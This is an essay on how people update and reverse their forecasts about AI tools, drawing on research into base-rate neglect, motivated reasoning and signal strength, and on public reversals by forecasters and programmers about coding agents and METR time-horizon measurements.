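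*Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) describes the classic evidence for base-rate neglect, an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People read a short description of a man and judged whether he was an engineer or a lawyer. Some knew that the description came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others knew that it came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that he was an engineer should have been 5.4 times as high in the first case. The average answers were 55% and 50%, which made the odds only 1.2 times as high.

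Benjamin and colleagues worked out what happens to such a person over a long series of evidence. Each piece counts fully when it arrives and loses influence with every later piece, so her belief always reflects the last few pieces and never settles, however much evidence accumulates. She can even become less confident after favorable evidence. If she is 90% sure that a tool is useful and her α is 0.8, a mildly favorable report (a likelihood ratio of 1.2) lowers her confidence to 87%, because she discounts her earlier belief each time she updates.

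A user whose opinion of a chatbot follows her latest session might still be well calibrated. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a person who ignored everything except the most recent signal could be perfectly calibrated, because the things she called 75% likely would happen 75% of the time. Her forecasts would still swing back and forth without her learning anything lasting.

### When the prediction is a year

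People who reverse themselves about a technology have often predicted a year, such as when AI will be able to do a certain job. A series of such predictions cannot show excess movement by itself. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any series of expected values, however erratic, there are circumstances in which someone who follows Bayes' rule would almost certainly produce it.

A twenty-year change in someone's average expected date doesn't by itself show that they were unreasonable. Suppose a researcher's average is 2050, and six months later it is 2030. She could have been 99% sure in advance of this change if she saw a 1% chance of discovering an obstacle so serious that her average would become 4030 instead, because 0.99 × 2030 + 0.01 × 4030 = 2050. Nobody thinks in exactly those terms, but many people give some chance to a very long delay or to the event never happening, and even a small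 chance can move an average a long way. A probability can't make a large change that was almost certain in advance, because it has to stay between 0% and 100%.

We could judge the swing if we knew her range of uncertainty. The average squared movement in an expected value must equal the average fall in the variance (the square of the standard deviation), so it can't exceed the starting variance. Suppose she had said in January that she was 90% sure the date would be between 2045 and 2055. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about three years and a variance of about 9. The square of a twenty-year move is 400, so she should have given such a move at most about a 2% chance (9 divided by 400). If her range had been 2030 to 2070, the variance would be about 148 and the limit about 37%. In the first case, the fault is overprecision in her January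 forecast.

Most people who name a year give no range. Many also mean the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened, and that year need not follow the averaging rule. A probability for a fixed date ("30% by the end of 2030") avoids both problems, so the limits on reversals apply to it.

### Steady revisions in one direction

A person's forecasts can reasonably keep moving in the same direction. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* argues against the demand that she should have seen where they were going and moved there at once. The martingale property doesn't support that demand either. It requires the average of her possible future probabilities to equal her current one, but it doesn't fix how they are distributed, so a high chance of a small rise can balance a low chance of a large fall.

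Questions with a deadline are the clearest case of a reasonable reversal. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each month of releasing a certain product, and a forecaster estimates the probability that it will do so within a year. She starts at 72%. If the product has not appeared after six months, she should be at 47%, and with one month to go she should be at 10%. She has gone from a confident yes to a confident no without making an error, and she knew from the start that her estimate would keep falling until the product appeared. At the start, the chance of her estimate falling to 10% in this way was 31%, the maximum that the reversal rule allows for a fall from 72% to 10%.

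The same lopsidedness appears without a deadline whenever a forecast is far from 50%. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a tool will help her team, and she runs a trial that has a 75% chance of going well if she is right and a 25% chance if she is wrong. There is a 65% chance that the trial goes well and her confidence rises to 92%, and a 35% chance that it goes badly and her confidence falls to 57%. She expects to be right, so she expects the trial to go well and make her more confident.

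Carlsmith thinks that people should usually expect to move toward what they already believe, and that repeatedly raising a low probability is a warning sign. He makes an exception for risks that depend on something probable. Suppose a programmer thinks there is an 80% chance that next year's AI agents will handle whole projects. If they do, she sees a 50% chance that her firm will stop hiring juniors, and if they don't, a 5% chance. Her overall probability is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%. She is 80% sure that it will soon rise, but only by nine points, to 50%.

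That limit helps guard against a pattern Carlsmith describes in himself and others. When a company releases a better AI model, people who had already expected better models become much more worried about AI. If they foresaw the improvement, its arrival should not have changed their views much. He thinks they had accepted the prediction in the abstract, but it did not feel real until they used the new model.

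We cannot tell from one series of revisions whether a forecaster is updating soundly in this way or reacting too slowly. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who has a tiny chance each day of making a gaffe that will lose him the election. If he makes none, a good forecaster's probability that he will win rises from 50% to 100% in steps so small that her total movement, the sum of the squared changes, is close to zero. Someone who reacts too slowly to everything could have the same record.

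A forecaster's record on many questions can show whether her reversals were reasonable responses to new evidence or corrections of poor starting estimates. If she gives each of twenty unrelated events a 20% chance and later becomes certain of ten of them, her starting estimates were too low, because only about four should have happened. Todd's habit of choosing a number halfway between an old trend and a faster new one is sound if he thinks the two are equally likely to continue. He should then expect to revise upward about half the time. If he revised upward on question after question, and the questions did not all depend on one burst of progress, he would have been giving the old trend too much weight.

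### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Whether a change of mind is reasonable depends on the strength of the evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence.

In their first experiment, which an earlier version of the paper describes in most detail, a computer chose one of two decks at random. One deck had more diamonds than spades, and the other had the same numbers reversed. Each participant knew the numbers, saw one card from the chosen deck, and estimated the probability that each deck had been chosen. If 70% of one deck was diamonds and the card was a diamond, the right answer was 70% for that deck. The researchers tested sixteen strengths of evidence, from decks that were almost evenly split to decks with about 95% of one suit,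 and analyzed the answers of 500 people.

People overreacted to evidence when the correct probability was below 60%, and they treated the very weakest evidence as about twice as strong as it was. They underreacted when the correct probability was above two-thirds, and the switch came at about 64%. If *S* is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the average participant behaved as if it were 0.88 × *S*^0.76. Under this formula, evidence that justifies 51% moves a person to about 52%, and evidence that justifies 95% moves her only to about 88%.

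Earlier researchers concluded that people generally underreact to evidence, but they had tested only signals strong enough that people underreact or are roughly right. Augenblick and colleagues note that a survey of 21 papers, with over 500 experimental conditions of this type, included none in which a single signal justified less than 60% confidence.

Augenblick and colleagues propose that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence because they can usually tell which way evidence points but have only a rough idea how far it should move them. Since they know their estimate of its strength is rough, they pull it toward a medium value. In line with this, people whose answers were more erratic showed both errors more strongly, and participants made smaller errors over the twelve rounds.

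People also misjudged when information was worth buying. When participants could pay to see up to three cards, most bought at least one from decks so evenly split that a card was not worth its price. When 73% of a deck was one suit, buying all three was the best choice, but 81% of participants bought fewer. Curiosity may explain some of the unnecessary purchases, but it cannot explain why people bought too few cards when the cards were worth the price.

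A card game is an artificial setting, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after various events in a game. Fans reacted too much to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and too little to baskets late in the fourth, which are strong evidence.

The researchers found the same pattern when they applied the movement test to markets with real money at stake. Prices of sports bets and of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. For the options, the switch came about two weeks before they expired. This evidence is less direct because the researchers had to use the time left to stand in for the strength of the news.

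### Holding on and then jumping

Some people keep a strong opinion about a tool through months of contrary evidence and then abandon that opinion in a week. A worked example suggests that misjudging the strength of the evidence does not explain this.

Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 10% chance that a new tool will be useful to her. Over several months she sees ten small signs that it will be, such as colleagues' remarks and minor successes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Then she sees one large sign with a ratio of 20, such as the tool finishing a project she had given up on. Assuming the signs are independent, the table shows how her estimate changes if she weighs them correctly, if she misjudges each one the way the card players did, and if she overlooks the small ones.

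| | Start | After ten small signs | After one large sign | Size of the last jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs everything correctly | 10% | 41% | 93% | 52 points |
| Misjudges strength like the card players | 10% | 55% | 90% | 35 points |
| Overlooks the small signs | 10% | 10% | 69% | 59 points |

A person who misjudges the strength of evidence starts to abandon her prediction too early and then changes it less than she should. Only the person who overlooks small signs holds on to her prediction and then changes it suddenly. That change looks like an overreaction, but she still ends up less convinced than the evidence warrants.

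The example may misrepresent the theory because it takes a curve fitted to single cards and applies it ten times. When Augenblick and colleagues showed people three cards at once, they gave the three less weight than one card carrying the same total information. People may therefore undercount many small signs that arrive together. The researchers also say that their account assumes people pay attention, and that some may ignore very weak information.

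The person may also not have been following the technology. Someone who tries a coding agent in March, dislikes it and tries again in December has seen little evidence in between, so a large change of mind may be the right response to the second trial. Augenblick and Rabin note that a person who misses some signals still passes their test, because she believes what a careful person with less information would believe. Whether she should have looked sooner is a separate question that depends on how much time, money or effort another trial would have taken.

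Stating a prediction without a probability can also make a small change look like a reversal. A manager who says "we won't adopt this" whenever her probability is below 50%, and "we will" whenever it is above, appears to reverse when she goes from 45% to 55%, though her movement (the squared change in probability) is only 0.01. Most public statements about technology don't include a probability, so an observer cannot tell this case from a move from 10% to 90%.

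Strong confirmation bias comes closest to producing the pattern by itself. In Augenblick and Rabin's model, a person who gives her existing belief far too much weight keeps moving in the direction of the first evidence she saw, whatever comes later. For a long time she changes her belief less than she should, and she becomes much too sure of it. If she then learns that she was wrong, she has to go from near certainty in one answer to certainty in the other all at once. On average, people with this bias change their beliefs more in total than a careful person would. The model requires only that she already held her first belief, not that she wanted it to be true.

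## How much does motivated reasoning contribute?

A person can show the confirmation bias in Augenblick and Rabin's model without caring which answer turns out to be right. But people who use a new tool often care. A translator may hope that machine translation stays poor, while a consultant who trains companies to use it may hope that it keeps improving, and these hopes could lead them to weigh the same evidence differently.

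### Wanted conclusions need reasons

Kunda distinguishes between reasoning with an accuracy goal, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, and reasoning with a directional goal, where a person wants a particular answer. Kunda argues that people with a directional goal still try to be rational. They search their memories for facts and rules that support the answer they want, without noticing that the search is one-sided. If they had wanted the opposite answer, they would have remembered different things and might have justified that answer instead. If they find too little support, they have to accept a conclusion they dislike.

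Experiments on how people see themselves fit this account. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong persuaded some extraverts and introverts that extraversion was beneficial, and others that introversion was. Both extraverts and introverts described themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was the better trait. But the extraverts still rated themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts did, whichever trait they had heard praised. In another of their studies, people persuaded that introversion was desirable were quicker to recall times they had behaved like introverts. Wanting to have a trait affected which memories people recalled, but their memories limited how much their view of themselves changed.

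Kunda does not discuss sudden reversals, but her account suggests how they could happen. Consider a programmer who doesn't want coding agents to be any good. In the summer of 2025 she had defensible reasons for doubting them, including METR's finding that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI. When a colleague praises an agent, she can reply that his task was easy or that he is bad at judging time. Then an agent finishes in an afternoon a job that she had failed to do in a week. Her earlier explanations don't account for that, and she may change her mind within days, though evidence had been building up for months. Not wanting agents to be good would give a skeptic a reason to overlook small signs, and in the previous section's example, only the skeptic who overlooked them changed her mind suddenly.

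Some evidence from politics suggests that people's wishes affect their judgments less when the facts are clear. While researchers were running a national survey in Britain, a video unexpectedly came out about Partygate, the scandal over parties that government staff held during Covid lockdowns. *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning* (Onishi, 2026) found that people then rated the government's performance lower, even if they supported the governing party. Supporters might still have lowered their ratings further if they had been less loyal. Evidence about a new tool is rarely as clear as a video, so wishes may affect people's judgments of it more.

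### Good news and bad news about oneself

Economists have tested for motivated reasoning by giving people hints about their own ability. Because the economists know how often the hints are correct, they can calculate how far each one should move a belief. Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, gave 656 undergraduates an IQ test and asked each of them how likely it was that they had scored in the top half. Each student then received four hints about which half they were in, each with a 75% chance of being correct, and gave a new probability after each hint.

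Students changed their beliefs about their own intelligence only 35% as much as Bayes' rule required, and those who got good news changed them 15% more than those who got bad news. Two good hints and two bad ones cancel out, but students who received them became more confident. When students judged a robot's performance from the same kind of hints, they followed Bayes' rule much more closely, which suggests that feelings about their own intelligence caused much of the error. Students with high scores made the same errors as students with low scores, so poor reasoning ability is an unlikely cause.

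Students reacted only slightly more to good news than to bad. A student who starts at 50% should rise to 75% after a good hint or fall to 25% after a bad one. If the average results apply to her, she rises by about 9 points or falls by about 8. About 16 points of her error come from reacting too little to any hint, and only about one point comes from preferring good news. Mobius and colleagues think both errors may come from wanting to think well of oneself. Giving good news extra weight can lead a person to overrate herself so much that she makes bad decisions, and reacting less to all news limits that risk.

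Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, found a similar pattern when they gave people information about their intelligence and looks. People followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news. After bad news, their answers were less predictable and took too little account of how strong the news was, and they became reluctant to learn more. When the subject was neutral, the direction of the news made no difference.

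Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, got a different result with a wider range of topics. At New York University, 326 people estimated the chances of four events. Two depended on rolls of virtual dice, one on past temperatures, and one on how well people did on a quiz of math and verbal skills. For each person, the researcher randomly chose some events whose outcomes would each decide an $80 prize. Each person then received three hints per event, each with a two-thirds chance of being correct.

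Coutts found that people gave more weight to hints that an event had not happened than to hints that it had. When the event was a prize or a good quiz result, bad news therefore counted for more than good news. But the same imbalance appeared with plain dice rolls, where nobody had a reason to prefer either outcome, so Coutts does not attribute it to motive. He also shows how a single comparison can mislead. People's answers were more lopsided about their own quiz results than about someone else's, which looks like pride, but they were about as lopsided about dice as about themselves. Mobius and colleagues' single comparison, with a robot, could mislead in the same way.

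Other experiments also have mixed results. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2020) lists three studies in which people gave more weight to good news than to bad news, and five that did not find this. The effect is therefore either small or limited to some people and settings. In a later study, Thaler found that only men were biased towards thinking they had performed well, while women on average followed Bayes' rule.

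A wish to feel capable also cannot explain the largest error in the learning experiments, because it would have raised the mirror tracers' forecasts after their trial, and those forecasts were far too low.

### What people remember later

People may weigh bad news fairly when they hear it but give it less weight later. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) gave people feedback on an IQ test and followed their beliefs over the next month. Good feedback had a lasting effect, while bad feedback lowered people's opinion of themselves at first but then its effect faded. People also recalled bad feedback less accurately. When Zimmermann paid people for accurate beliefs, the bias shrank, which suggests that some could still remember the bad news if they had a reason to.

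This may explain part of the disagreement among the other experiments, which were too short to show it. Coutts's sessions, for example, lasted about 75 minutes. A user who blames herself when a project with an AI tool goes wrong might likewise judge her own skill fairly that week and too generously a month later. If she blames the tool, she has no such reason to forget the failure, and a skeptic may remember the tool's failures better than its successes.

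People also misremember what they used to do and think. In two experiments that Kunda describes, researchers persuaded some people that brushing their teeth or consuming caffeine was bad for their health, and others that it was good. The first group then reported having done it less often in the recent past. They may have wanted to believe they had lived healthily. Alternatively, people may have changed their attitudes without noticing and then inferred their past behavior from their new attitudes, an explanation Kunda finds plausible for the toothbrushing experiment.

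The same could happen with forecasts. A manager who now uses an AI tool every day may infer that she always expected it to be useful. If she gave it a 20% chance in January but now remembers giving it 40%, she will believe her forecast had a Brier score of 0.36 instead of 0.64, and she will trust her next forecast more than she should. She may also not realize that she changed her mind.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe after an event that one had expected it. Kunda lists it among the biases that persisted when researchers gave people incentives or instructions to be accurate. This is evidence against wishful thinking as its main cause, because payment for accuracy did weaken the wishful bias in Zimmermann's experiment. Kunda argues that trying harder helps only people who have a better way of reasoning available. People who can't recall their earlier opinion and didn't write it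 down have little to go on except their present one.

### Telling a wish from an earlier belief

Someone with no preference about a study's result may still dismiss it, though people often accuse others of motivated reasoning for dismissing studies they dislike. For example, two engineers might read a study reporting that AI agents speed up programming. Beforehand, both thought there was an 80% chance that the study was sound, in which case its result would be correct. Otherwise it was worthless, and equally likely to report a speedup or no speedup. The first engineer was already 80% sure that agents help, while the second thought it only 10% likely.

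By Bayes' rule, the first engineer should now be 86% sure that the study is sound, and the second only 44% sure. Neither cares which answer is right. The second engineer trusts the study less because its result surprised her, and a surprising result is a reason to suspect a mistake.

She should still raise her belief that agents help from 10% to 50%, because the study's result was nine times as likely if they help as if they don't. If she stays at 10%, she has made an error. But an observer can't tell whether she has made this error just from seeing her criticize the study. The observer would also have to know her beliefs before and after reading it, and how likely she had thought the study was to be sound.

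Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two common kinds of experiment don't isolate the effect of people's wishes. In one, researchers describe the same study methods to everyone but change which political side the result favors. In the other, they change which party endorses a piece of information. In both, people may respond differently because they find one result more plausible, or one party more trustworthy, than the other. A survey on AI would have the same weakness. If illustrators rated AI images lower than accountants did, the illustrators might be protecting their profession, or they might be better at spotting faults in pictures.

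Thaler designed an experiment that keeps earlier beliefs out of the comparison. He asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, on subjects such as crime, climate change and gun laws. For example, participants learned that the rate of murder and manslaughter was 54 per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and guessed the rate in 2016. Each participant gave a number she thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. She then received a message that the answer was higher than her guess, or that it was lower. The message came either from a source that was always right or from one that was always wrong, and she estimated the chance that it came from the source that was always right.

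The message gave her no information about its source. By her own account, the true answer was equally likely to be above or below her guess, so the accurate and inaccurate sources were equally likely to send "higher". Whatever she believed about crime, she should have given the same estimate of the chance that the source was accurate after either message. But people thought messages that suited their political party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the accurate source than messages that went against it. The gap was larger for stronger partisans, and messages on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, fell in between. The main result held up when Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants.

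The bias also made people harder to correct. Their wrong guesses tended to lean in the direction their party favored, so accurate messages on those questions were usually unwelcome. On political questions, participants trusted the false messages about 6 points more than the true ones.

The design depends on people reporting guesses they consider equally likely to be too high or too low, because otherwise the message carries information. Thaler checked whether misreported guesses could explain his results and found it unlikely. The results are strong evidence that wishes can distort how people judge evidence, at least in politics.

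### How a small bias can add up

Thaler's model treats a wish as an extra piece of evidence that the person counts without realizing it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio × wish factor.

The wish factor is 1 for someone with no preference, above 1 if she wants the claim to be true, and below 1 if she wants it to be false. Near the middle of the scale, a 9-point gap corresponds to a factor of about 1.2 for a welcome message and 1/1.2 for an unwelcome one. A wish therefore had about the same effect as one weak hint.

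That error is small for any one piece of evidence, but it could matter a lot to someone who receives many weak pieces. The table uses the earlier example of a skeptic who gives a tool a 10% chance of being useful, sees ten small signs that it is (each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2) and then sees one large sign (a ratio of 20). In this version, a wish distorts the likelihood ratio of every sign by a factor of 1.2.

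| | Start | After ten small signs | After one large sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no preference | 10% | 41% | 93% |
| Wants the tool to be useless | 10% | 10% | 65% |
| Wants the tool to be useful | 10% | 81% | 99% |

The person who wants the tool to be useless doesn't change her estimate during the months of small signs, because her wish exactly cancels the effect of each one. The large sign then raises her estimate by 55 points. The person who wants the tool to be useful reaches 81% after the small signs, when the evidence justifies 41%. The two are then 71 points apart, and the large sign reduces the gap to 34 points.

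This illustration assumes that a wish distorts how people judge the tenth piece of evidence as much as the first. Thaler did not test that assumption, since his participants judged only one message on each subject. People's wishes about a software tool may also be weaker than their political loyalties.

The second row nearly matches the result for a person who simply overlooks small signs, who goes from 10% to 69%. So we would expect a long delay followed by a jump from a motivated skeptic, but also from a busy person who wasn't paying attention.

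### What people have at stake in a new tool

None of these experiments tested beliefs about a technology the participants were learning to use. They can suggest which stakes in AI are likely to bias people, but not how large the bias would be.

A threat to someone's identity is a likely cause of motivated reasoning. Hutmacher and colleagues argue that people are more prone to it the more central a belief is to how they see themselves. A person who reads that coffee is unhealthy may resist this more because she thinks of herself as a coffee drinker than because she would miss the taste. By this reasoning, a programmer who takes pride in her craft should be more resistant to evidence that agents write good code than an economist who programs only to analyze her data.

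But people can protect their self-image without disputing the evidence. Kunda describes work by Abraham Tesser and colleagues, who found that people outdone by someone similar to themselves came to see the activity as less important to who they are. A programmer might accept that agents write better code than she does and decide that the real skill was always designing the system. Her forecast for AI could then be accurate even though she felt threatened.

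About 10% of the students in Mobius and colleagues' experiment were willing to pay to avoid learning how they had done on the IQ test, and less confident students were more likely to do this. A worker who is unsure of her skills might similarly put off trying a tool to avoid finding out that it can do part of her job. If her employer then makes her try it, her opinion may change abruptly, even if she weighs what she sees correctly.

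Having to argue for a position seems to bias people more than belonging to a side does. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested both with real proposals from American referendums. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which people learn things should not affect what they finally believe, so they tested whether it did. In their first study, people learned which party's members supported a proposal either before or after reading reasons for and against it. A party endorsement had more than twice as much influence on how people said they would vote as a reason in favor of the proposal. But it had no more influence when people learned of it first, so there was no sign that it changed how they read the reasons.

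In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against it. When they knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. Arguing a side therefore shifted people's views, and knowing the side before reading shifted them further.

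If this carries over to technology, people who regularly argue about AI in public should be more biased than people who just use it. A columnist who has promised her editor a piece on why AI is overrated already knows her side when she reads the next study. The evidence is weaker for someone privately choosing a tool. Little and Nunnari mention one similar experiment in which people's final decision was what to consume, and it found no effect of order.

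A financial stake by itself has had less effect in the laboratory. Coutts found that an $80 prize did not change how people weighed evidence, and Barron found that people offered £10 prizes gave no extra weight to good news. These sums are tiny compared with what a career or a company is worth, though. In METR's 2025 trial, the machine learning experts, whose careers are tied to AI, predicted almost the same time saving as the economists. A large bias from working in the field should have made their forecast higher. But both groups could earn money for an accurate forecast and probably relied on the same earlier studies, so a smaller bias might not have shown up.

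In real life, people also choose their stakes, and optimists may be more likely to put money into a technology. Suppose a hundred people estimate how much a new tool will be worth. Their estimates are right on average but vary widely, and the ten with the highest estimates start companies. Those ten founders are likely to be too optimistic on average, even without any wishful thinking. Mobius and colleagues note a similar argument that people tend to choose activities at which they overrate their ability. A founder's optimism is therefore weak evidence of motivated reasoning. In any case, by Todd's count, company leaders' forecasts about AI have been only slightly too optimistic.

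People may also come to want what they already expect. In a 1960 experiment described by Kunda, William McGuire persuaded people that certain events were more likely than they had thought, and they then saw those events as more desirable. Someone who decides on good evidence that AI will transform her profession may likewise start to look forward to it. A survey would then show that people who want AI to succeed also expect it to, even though the wish did not cause the expectation.

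METR's employees reported the smallest gains from AI in its 2026 survey. They may have been more accurate than others because they knew about METR's 2025 trial, which had measured a slowdown. But they could also have given the same answers because they wanted to be consistent with their organization's best-known result.

The last kind of stake is the effort a person has already spent. Research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, suggests that people adjust their opinions to fit what they have done. Festinger and Carlsmith got people to describe a boring task as great fun. Those paid $1 later rated the task 1.35 on average on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with −0.45 for people who had not described it. Those paid $20 rated it only about −0.05, presumably because the money was reason enough to say what they had said. According to Kunda, researchers now think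 that opinions shift like this only when people freely chose to do something with foreseeable bad consequences, because that conflicts with their view of themselves as decent and sensible.

Someone who chose to spend her weekends learning a tool probably wants to find it useful more than a colleague whose employer ordered the training does. Someone who turned the training down has a reason to hope it was a waste of time. Comparing their opinions would not measure the effect of these wishes, because the three probably expected different things from the tool to begin with.

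The arcade-game experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that an explanation of this kind can easily fit opposite results. About half of the students who had trained on faulty buttons and then bought the better scroll bars went back to the buttons. One could say they were justifying their 15 games of practice with the buttons. If they had instead kept using scroll bars that were no better, one could have said they were justifying the points they had spent.

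## What changed the minds of people who reversed in public?

People can easily invent motives after the fact, so the reasons they give for reversing a prediction about AI need checking against the evidence they had at the time. That is possible only when both the original prediction and the reversal are on record, as they are in these five cases.

| Who | First claim | Later claim | Time between |
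|---|---|---|---|
| Andrej Karpathy, AI researcher | AI agents "just don't work" (October 2025) | Agents do 80% of his coding (January 2026) | 3 months |
| Ajeya Cotra, AI forecaster | At the end of 2026, AI will manage half of the software tasks that take an expert 24 hours (January 14, 2026) | The figure will be over 100 hours (March 5, 2026) | 7 weeks |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of *AI 2027* | Even odds by December 2030 of AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work (January 2026) | He and his co-authors give 35–65% before 2028 (November 2026) | 10 months |
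| A blogger who builds AI products | The people most excited about AI coding tools have never used them | Many senior engineers no longer write code | 2 years |
| A senior software engineer | An agent does a week's task in two days (January 2026) | Writing code by hand, slowly, gives the best results | Several months |

A person may reverse because the tool changed, because she learned more about a tool that stayed much the same, because the tool improved only a little but enough to become worth using, or because she had misread the evidence behind her first claim. If that claim was a forecast and the tool changed faster than she expected, the forecast was wrong, though it may have been reasonable when she made it.

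### A small improvement and a large change in use

In November 2025 Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left the rest to agents, and in December those proportions reversed. According to The Decoder, he attributed this to agents crossing "some kind of threshold of coherence" that month. In a February post quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

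Measurements of AI progress look much smoother. METR estimates each AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes about half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, horizons have grown exponentially since 2019.

A steadily improving tool can still change how someone works within weeks. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes for a typical job. If she gives it to an agent, she spends 20 minutes writing the request and checking the result. If the agent fails, she spends another 20 minutes clearing up and then does the job by hand. When the agent succeeds with probability *s*, the job takes her on average

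20 + (1 − *s*) × 80 minutes,

which equals 60 when *s* is 50%. At 45% the agent costs her four minutes a job, and at 55% it saves her four. If most of her jobs are alike, she goes from doing nearly everything by hand to handing nearly everything over, for a gain of four minutes an hour. "It didn't work before and it works now" would describe her decisions accurately but make the tool's improvement sound much larger than it was.

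Karpathy may have seen a real jump, since he also described agents that kept working on problems after a person would have given up. But his change in habits can't show whether he did, because a small improvement that crossed a threshold would have looked the same to him.

His two claims also conflict less than they seem to. In October he was talking mainly about agents that could stand in for an employee, and he complained that they had no working memory and could not reliably operate a computer. In January he was talking about writing code, and he still warned that agents build on wrong assumptions, don't ask when they are confused, and write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He said the main effect was being able to take on more projects, and he didn't claim a large speedup.

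Less famous programmers reported the same change at about the same time. *My personal tipping point* (levon003, 2026) dates it to the week of January 12–16, 2026, when agents running Claude Opus 4.5 first wrote most of the blogger's code. levon003 spent 30 minutes adding an interactive menu to a data-processing program so that colleagues who don't program could use it, a job that would not have been worth doing by hand.

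levon003 felt "a strong sense of dread" about all this, and worried about losing the job. Wishful thinking is therefore an unlikely explanation. When people with different hopes change their habits within weeks of one another, a changed tool is the likeliest common cause. But they were not independent witnesses, because levon003 had been reading about other people's conversions on social media for a while.

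### A sound argument applied to the wrong case

Some people find a fault in their earlier reasoning. Artanis' *I need to eat (some of) my words* revisits the blogger's two-year-old post that called AI a bubble. The blogger wrote it just after their team tested AI agents on office tasks such as booking meetings and sending emails, and found that people could trust them with almost nothing. The post argued that small errors compound. An agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps completes 1,000 steps without an error about once in 23,000 attempts.

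The arithmetic was right, but it did not allow for the agent correcting its own mistakes. Faulty code often fails to run and produces an error message showing where it went wrong, which the agent can use to try again. If it repairs nine errors in ten this way, the error rate per step falls to 0.1%, and the agent gets through 1,000 steps 37% of the time. Artanis says this ability to self-correct was what the earlier post failed to predict.

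Part of the change came from better tools. But programmers have always had error messages to alert them to mistakes, while a person who sends an email to the wrong address finds out only when somebody complains. The blogger could have asked two years earlier whether results from email would carry over to code. The blogger therefore reversed only the claim about coding, still calls AI a bubble, and expects tangible effects across most of the economy to take decades.

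### A forecast that one measurement overturned

Cotra's reversal is the easiest to check, because she gave numbers both times. When she made her January forecast, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up recently, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Then METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

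The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was weak evidence by itself. Cotra said she did not take the number literally. She gave more weight to the fact that Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into a form computers can run), each of which would have taken people weeks or months.

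This was reason enough to abandon the old forecast, but her new one was much higher. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from 12 hours in February, they would have reached about 32 hours ten months later, within her January range. To pass 100 hours, they would have had to double every 3.3 months. Her new guess therefore assumed either that progress would be much faster or that Opus 4.6's true horizon was longer than the 12 hours measured.

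The measure then became harder to rely on. In March, METR (2026) noted that its suite had only about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours, and that its estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned in the title that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

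Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information for the claim that the best models now have a horizon of about one human working week, which doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon would reach about 52 hours at the end of December. Cotra's January median would be about half that figure, and her March guess nearly double it.

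However, neither forecast is clearly wrong yet. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. A systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 52-hour horizon could be anywhere from 23 to 120 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the evidence for how fast horizons are growing is better than the evidence for how long they are.

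A long horizon on METR's tasks also doesn't mean that AI can do a week of someone's ordinary work. The tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check, and METR warns that real jobs are messier. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's warnings give reason to expect some gap, but one this large matters to anyone who changed a forecast about real jobs because of METR's chart.

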